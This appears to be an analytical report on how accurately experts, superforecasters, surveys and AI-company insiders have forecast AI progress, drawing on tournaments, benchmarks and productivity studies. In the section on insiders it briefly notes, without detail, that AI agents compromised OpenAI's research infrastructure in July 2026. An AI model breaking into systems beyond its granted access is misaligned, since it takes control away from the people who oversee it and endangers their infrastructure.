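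Steinhardt had believed that AI experts would forecast worse than Hypermind's participants, but he later ranked experts from another tournament above both that tournament's superforecasters and Hypermind. He suspects that the experts he first had in mind did badly because he was recalling casual hallway conversations, whereas tournament participants had to give careful numbers and were offered small rewards. His comparison of experts and superforecasters was provisional because the forecasts were for 2024 and the result was not yet known, so he used the Metaculus forecast instead.

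### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

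The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI. QuALITY tests whether models understand long texts. For the olympiad question, forecasters predicted when AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
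|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected less progress than occurred, but the experts were considerably less surprised. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four outcomes makes the combined result about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the skilled forecasters'. Better language models caused all four outcomes, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the ratio would have been strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

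The experts' advantage on AI may also have come from optimism about technology in general. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology too, and there it made them less accurate. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram that year, and experts predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50.

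Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

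These overall scores are weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a formula that always predicts no change scores well on both.

The participants also forecast two of the inputs to AI progress, and they expected both to grow more slowly than they had before. In a comparison with Epoch AI's figures, Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, converts their answers into growth rates:

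| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending on the largest run | 6–11% a year | 6–20% a year | 34–91% a year |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.6× a year | 1.4× to 1.7× a year | 1.6× to 4.5× a year |

The spending forecasts look much too low so far. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $60 million. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million. Later estimates of spending growth range from 2.4× to 3.5× a year, or 140% to 250%. However, the growth rates in the table cover 2024 to 2050, so they allow for a long period of slow growth that may still come.

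Participants expected a slowdown because they had seen one trend in compute break and did not expect a new one to begin. One team noted that an older trend implied a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion for the largest training run of 2021, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Another team saw costs stuck at around $10 million.

The efficiency question used Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet measure, which had improved by 1.7× a year. The range of the superforecasters' answers was entirely below that rate. One participant wrote that such growth is hard to sustain and usually reverts to the mean. Others worried that nobody was still trying to improve on this measure, which is a fair point about the question but would not slow AI progress.

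Hadshar then put these growth rates into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which resembles Cotra's but estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. These are not the participants' own forecasts. When asked directly, superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model gives 53% with their inputs. Much of their doubt therefore came from something other than slow growth in compute and efficiency.

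### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run a series of larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the most recent survey, which covered 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The main question is when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider only what would be feasible and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

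In 2016, the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. By 2022, the date had moved only one year earlier, to 2060. Fourteen months later, in 2023, it had moved another thirteen years earlier, to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Expected dates for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 earlier than before and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. This small shift is odd if researchers changed their date for high-level machine intelligence because they had reassessed what AI can do, since reaching that level requires AI to master all the individual tasks. Their general impression of the field may have changed more than their view of any particular problem.

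Forecasts also depend on which researchers answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019, which suggests that forecasts have not moved steadily towards earlier dates. Among people who had also answered in 2016, the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060, for a slightly different definition of human-level AI.

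Wording makes an even larger difference. Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than for every *task*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. Respondents may have thought of occupations as including more physical work, or they may have been more cautious because they thought about surgeons and truck drivers first.

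The survey also varied the form of the question. Some respondents named the year by which they would assign a given probability, such as 50%, while others gave a probability for a given year. The first group expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years and the second in 34. The published date of 2047 weights both forms equally, and nobody knows which form is more accurate.

Survey definitions of human-level AI have also become stricter. An earlier survey asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2016 survey asked when they would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that the stricter definition should produce later dates even if opinions are the same.

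Because of these effects, no single date from the surveys reliably measures what researchers believe. The change from 2022 to 2023 is more reliable, because both surveys used the same wording and included both forms of the question. The 48-year fall in the date for occupations, from 2164 to 2116, was also statistically significant among respondents who named a year. But only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and Grace and colleagues warn that expertise in AI does not imply skill at forecasting.

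The main dates forecast in the surveys are decades away, but one of the task forecasts already looks much too late. In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Three years later, in November 2026, a proof found with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

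### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A much smaller and more enthusiastic group did better. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 participants included experienced forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra, who came third. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

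Epoch AI published an analysis of the results. The last column of the table divides the actual gain by the median participant's forecast of the gain, so 1 is a perfect forecast and a higher number means that the median participant underestimated the gain. The column measures gains on the logistic scale for percentage scores and on a logarithmic scale for revenue and public concern.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
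|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.5 |
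| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, though FrontierMath involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast submitted before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median submitted afterwards was about 10 points too high. These errors partly cancelled out when Epoch AI combined all the answers. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final score came from Epoch AI's, which tend to give lower results.

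Among the benchmarks, forecasts for Cybench had the largest error. Some participants called the tasks hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at these tasks could also help attackers. On SWE-bench Verified, participants expected scores to climb quickly to near the ceiling, as often happens once scores start rising steeply, but progress slowed at around 80%.

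Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels that it assigns to its models. They gave a 60% chance of a higher level for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that level rose too. Forecasters often score such answers by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. For these three it is

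(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

The most surprising error was on revenue, because this group was unusually confident in AI yet forecast only about half of what the companies earned. Part of the error came from an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, which included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The correct total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same 3.4-fold growth to that total would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion and removed two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since many participants extended past growth of two to three times a year and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

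Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. An accurate one-year forecast is therefore little evidence that someone is right about the next decade.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has been building a more systematic record through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month and answer some of them again later. At its launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

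*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the predictions of AI company leaders, several of whom expected AI to match or surpass people between 2026 and 2029. The panel's members also disagreed widely with each other, but their professions did not explain why. Of 408 comparisons between professional groups, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Superforecasters usually gave forecasts close to the experts', and where the two groups differed, the superforecasters mostly expected less progress.

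Several of the panel's forecasts have already proved too cautious. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came little more than a year after the experts answered. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026, although an early event does not by itself make the 60% forecast wrong.

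Another forecast proved too low within weeks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the 2026 forecast implied about two. A reader pointed out that the best earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. Luck on a few problems therefore accounts for much of the apparent four-year error.

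ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters expected AI to beat them on it by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

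Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while new AI systems keep entering. Many superforecasters on the panel had raised similar objections when they gave their early date. They expected AI to pass this test sooner because they thought it was easy, which is different from expecting AI to become a better forecaster.

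### The panel's revisions in 2026

In April and May 2026, the panel again answered a question from its first survey about how important AI would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale. On that scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed.

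The averages don't show that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by as much. Still, superforecasters closed much of the gap with the experts in nine months, and their most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

The panel also gave dates for artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they would, the median expert expected this agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Even after the upward revisions, these dates were still two decades later than the company leaders' dates.

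Panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and a later METR chart shows the same model at about four hours.

This forecast seems to rest on the wrong part of the trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months takes one doubling every 216 days, close to the 204 days that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025. METR had already found faster rates for recent models at the 50% level:

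| Doubling time | Based on | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 216 days | Median expert's forecast | 3.4 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 10.9 hours |

The median expert also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Naam's index-based estimate from November 2026 already puts OpenAI at about nine hours.

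### The dispute over the scenario question

The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, but this figure, one of the panel's most quoted results, turned out not to be a probability. It came from the first survey, which described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

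Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the survey asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The two can differ, just as a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Two panelists could therefore answer 20% while holding different views. One might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a fifth of the panel to describe it as rapid. The other might see a 20% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, and an 80% chance that nobody will.

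A member of the institute's team replied that asking people to predict the panel's later judgement makes it possible to reward accurate answers to a vague question. That is a good reason to ask the question this way, but a share of votes is still not a probability. The institute then reworded the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario (confirmed in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel).

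Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as AI that handles about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no suitable option. The team member answered that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already come true. Bouchard's objection now looks weaker for software, because by October 2026, with four years left, OpenAI's agents were finishing 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. But a scale that starts so high can still make moderate or rapid progress look like the normal expectation.

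### Do trend lines help?

Short-term forecasts seem to be more accurate when there is a trend to extend. On RE-Bench, where the actual score was 1.13, participants who forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to base their forecasts on earlier rates of improvement. In the 2022 tournament, the formula that extended existing trends was at least as accurate as the typical participant and the combined forecast.

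A trend can also mislead, especially when scores are still near the bottom of a benchmark. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that developers would need better algorithms, not just larger models. Extending that trend would have given a forecast even lower than 12.7%. For revenue and METR's time horizon, participants had useful trends but assumed growth that was too slow. Exponential growth bias would produce this error, but so would deliberately relying on a longer history.

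None of these records show how much using a trend line helps, because the contests also differ in other ways. AI Digest's participants forecast one year ahead and were mostly enthusiasts, while the 2022 tournament looked two or three years ahead and included many sceptics. Optimism alone does not explain the AI Digest group's better results, since participants who predicted the earliest dates for high-level machine intelligence did no better than the rest of the group.

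Forecasters' errors on benchmarks were more consistent in direction than their errors on adoption or economic effects. Their forecasts were too low on most benchmark questions, with SWE-bench Verified and the test with altered images as the main exceptions. Outside the laboratory, AI Digest's participants underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Forecasters also expected too much of climate technology, where their errors concerned costs and deployment.

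The format of benchmark questions may contribute to the bias. Forecasters are usually predicting the best score by any system, and that record can rise but not fall. A disappointing model leaves it unchanged, while one unexpected success such as Minerva raises it immediately. Forecasters who picture typical progress will therefore tend to guess too low.

Forecasters also seem to find it harder to judge their own uncertainty on questions about AI's effects. AI Digest let participants give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, very close to the ideal 80%, compared with 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue. Epoch AI suggests that participants had less good data to extrapolate from on the last two questions. But two questions in a single year are very little evidence, and most of LEAP's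 forecasts on adoption will not resolve until 2030. One of them is that generative AI will assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by then, up from about 4% in late 2024.

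## Do people inside AI companies judge the pace better than outsiders?

The leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median LEAP expert does. They may be right because they know things the experts don't, such as how well the next model works, or wrong because they have staked their money and careers on rapid progress. The dates for a few of their public forecasts have now passed, and several studies have tested how well people who use AI at work judge its effect.

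### What insiders can see

Insiders work with models months before the public does. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had not released. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results from a test the company runs on every new model. The model has to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3× faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52× faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. These figures depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't describe real training runs, but they let staff compare each model with the last before outsiders can try it.

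Insiders also know which ideas failed. Published papers usually describe methods that worked, often in small models, while companies that train frontier models learn whether the gains hold at full scale. OpenAI's researchers could track the error of their base models from one generation to the next, but the company did not publish those figures until late 2026.

Plans for compute are just as hard to see from outside. In July 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra models again. The computing power assigned to Astra experiments fell 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, so the total hardly changed. Until OpenAI published these details in September, an outsider who had heard only about the August restrictions would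 have expected a much larger drop in training.

Insiders' public statements are often less precise than their knowledge. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that the cost of producing a given level of intelligence was falling about 4× a year, while spending was rising something like 10× a year. Epoch AI estimates that spending is rising only 3.5× a year. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) puts the yearly fall in the cost of a given level of intelligence at 40×. Amodei was talking about better algorithms, and OpenAI may have meant the price of using a model, but it gave no definition. A forecaster who relied on insiders for the rate of cost decline could be wrong by a factor of ten.

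### What may distort their view

Leaders of AI companies have a reason to describe progress as rapid, because they need investors, customers and recruits to believe it is. They can also have a reason to understate the pace. Anthropic, for example, uses an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold in its risk assessments, so a high estimate could bring demands for stricter precautions.

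People who doubt that AI will advance quickly are less likely to join a company betting on it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his cofounders were among the first to recognize how much AI would improve with more compute and data, and that this was part of why they left OpenAI to start Anthropic. They turned out to be right about scaling, so this selection may have favoured good judgement. But a company founded on a shared belief may have few people who would notice early if that belief stopped being true.

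Employees also see some parts of their company much better than others. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that in autumn 2025 AI was writing around 90% of the code on a minority of Anthropic's teams and about 50% across the company. Someone on one of those teams could honestly report a figure almost twice the company average. As Karpathy's reversal showed, a few weeks with a better tool can also change even an expert's impression of the whole field.

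### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei made the most disputed insider forecast at the same Council on Foreign Relations event, on March 10, 2025. He said he thought that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that by March 2026 it might be "writing essentially all" of it.

He didn't say whose code he meant. Greenblatt charitably assumes he meant Anthropic's own, since the forecast looks much worse for software in general. Even then, whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as code. One count covers only merged code, which programmers have added to a shared codebase. A broader count also includes scripts that somebody runs once and throws away, which AI is more likely to have written.

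| Date | Source | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90%, "on many teams" |
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | about 50% of merged code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | more than 80% of merged code |
| 2026 | Anthropic's leaders | 90% or more, including scripts and experiments |

In October, Amodei first called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic and added the qualification about teams only when the interviewer pressed him. Greenblatt objects more to that first statement than to the forecast itself, because many journalists repeated it without the qualification.

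For merged code, the forecast was clearly wrong when it came due. Greenblatt expected the 90% to take 9 to 15 months rather than 3 to 6. The figure for May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, is consistent with the upper end of that range, because Anthropic says its count misses some of Claude's work. Amodei was still right about the direction, since Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code before Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. The twelve-month statement can't be scored because Amodei said only that it "may" happen.

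One missed forecast is also weak evidence about a forecaster. Greenblatt reads Amodei's words as giving about a 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, which implies a 35% chance of a miss. A sceptic who gave the prediction a 25% chance would have given the miss a 75% chance, only about twice as high as Amodei's.

### Other forecasts that have come due

Elon Musk made a bolder forecast and missed by more. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Musk suggested in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. By then, models could beat the best people in some competitions, but they still failed at many tasks ordinary professionals can do.

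OpenAI did better with a more modest target. In October 2025, as The Information reported, Jakub Pachocki said the company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had succeeded, though Fortune (2026) noted that this was according to the company's own metrics. The AI only had to work under human direction, which is much easier than working alone. OpenAI could also direct its staff and chips towards the target, which no outside forecaster can do.

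OpenAI's next target has already become less clear, so forecasters will find it hard to say whether the company has met it. OpenAI originally planned to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. In a later post reported by The Decoder, Pachocki and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research by that date, working with people.

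A month after setting these targets, OpenAI made a forecast that proved far too cautious. Citing its research progress, it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In May 2026, one of its own models disproved the unit distance conjecture. In September, AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

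Commercial interest can't explain this error. OpenAI had every reason to promise discoveries and knew its unreleased models better than anyone, yet its forecast was about two years too late for a result that was only one year away. Outsiders did worse. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by the end of 2027, and the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054.

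### Can people tell how much AI speeds them up?

Much of what insiders know about the pace comes from their own work, so it matters whether people can judge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports METR's first trial of this, in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks. The tasks took two hours on average and came from large open-source projects that the developers had worked on for about five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

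Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

Experts made a similar mistake, and those who knew more about AI were not meaningfully more accurate. Machine-learning specialists, some of them from frontier companies, predicted a 38% reduction in working time, and economists predicted 39%.

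The slowdown itself may not apply to other settings. These developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and the interval ran from 2% to 39%. AI tools have also improved. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
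| Returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models cause "material acceleration", but METR no longer trusts this kind of trial to measure how much.

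Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working 3× faster with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median reported gain was 1.4× to 2×, depending on the wording.

Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If nothing else gets faster, the average speed-up is

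0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9×

But without AI, this person would not have built the website. If the website matters little, the week's work is hardly more valuable than before.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and found both claims overstated. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3× for March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial without their noticing. METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of other people's work more accurately.

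### From faster staff to faster progress

The best-known figure from inside a company is higher than METR's. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about 4× as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions.

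In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a literal 4× gain would require AI to be as useful as having every employee work, think and hold meetings four times as fast. He considers this very unlikely and estimates the gain at about 1.55×. If it were 4×, his median estimate for when AI can fully automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. A single reliable productivity figure from inside a company could therefore change an outsider's forecast more than another year of benchmark results.

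Even a true fourfold gain would not make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose a researcher takes four days to prepare an experiment, which then runs for four days. If AI makes the preparation four times as fast, the whole cycle falls from eight days to five, a speedup of only 1.6×. Even instant preparation would only double the pace.

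Real research is more flexible, since people with more time can design better experiments or find smaller ones that answer the same question. Greenblatt allows for this with the formula

pace of algorithmic research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is how much faster staff work and C is the growth in compute for experiments. If compute stays the same and staff work 4× as fast, algorithmic research goes about 2.15× as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which don't speed up when staff do. Overall progress is then

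2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75×

The table applies the same calculation to other gains.

| Staff work faster by | Algorithmic research | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55× (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 4× (Anthropic's poll) | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 5.3× | 2.5× | 2.0× |
| 40× | 7.6× | 5.4× |

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. A fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by 1.3× if the exponent on labour were 0.3, and by 2.1× if it were 0.7. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. If that means a 40× gain, either Anthropic's model of research must be very different from Greenblatt's, or its staff's 4× doesn't mean that they work four times as fast. Greenblatt wants the company to publish its reasoning.

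Thomas Kwa of METR reaches a higher estimate by using the amount of code merged instead of people's opinions. Anthropic's staff merged 8× as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises to 8^0.5, or 2.8, times its earlier level. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code, so the eightfold rise suggests that code can increase without a proportional increase in other work.

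Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5×, because AI probably helps less with the most important code. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions, and counting lines of code may overstate the gain. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8× as many lines for a task. Adjusting for that would reduce the eightfold rise in lines to 4.4×, and the gain in output to 2.1×. Anthropic has also found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude now writes it.

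Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates of the gain at Anthropic differ by a factor of 1.6, but they are closer when converted into overall progress, at 1.4× and 1.2×. An employee who feels four times as productive could sincerely expect a revolution within a year, even if the company's models improve only slightly faster than they otherwise would.

### How far ahead the advantage reaches

Todd's comparison of forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 favours insiders. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, most AI experts and Todd expected slower progress than occurred. For example, Todd had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best model reached 94% in September. He suggests that when leaders say something will happen in six months, forecasters should expect it in 6 to 18 months. Amodei's 90% forecast fits this rule, but Musk's forecast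 does not.

However, progress was unusually fast in those 18 months, so anyone who always predicts rapid progress would have scored well, even without inside information. Outsiders can also forecast accurately over a year, as the AI Digest participants did on two benchmarks in 2025. Todd's explanation of his errors is better evidence that inside information helps. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. People who could see results from the next models had a better chance of getting this right.

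There is much less evidence on longer forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations that same month, Amodei said it would take two, three or maybe four years, and put his confidence at 70% or 80%. Four years from then is 2029, so even statements from one company in the same month allow dates from late 2026 to 2029.

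In a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance and proposed judging the forecast in July 2027. He also worked out what would have to happen first if Anthropic was right, although the company never endorsed these milestones:

| Date | Research engineers work faster by | Tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8× | one day |
| June 2026 | almost 3× | two weeks |
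| September 2026 | 5× | many months |

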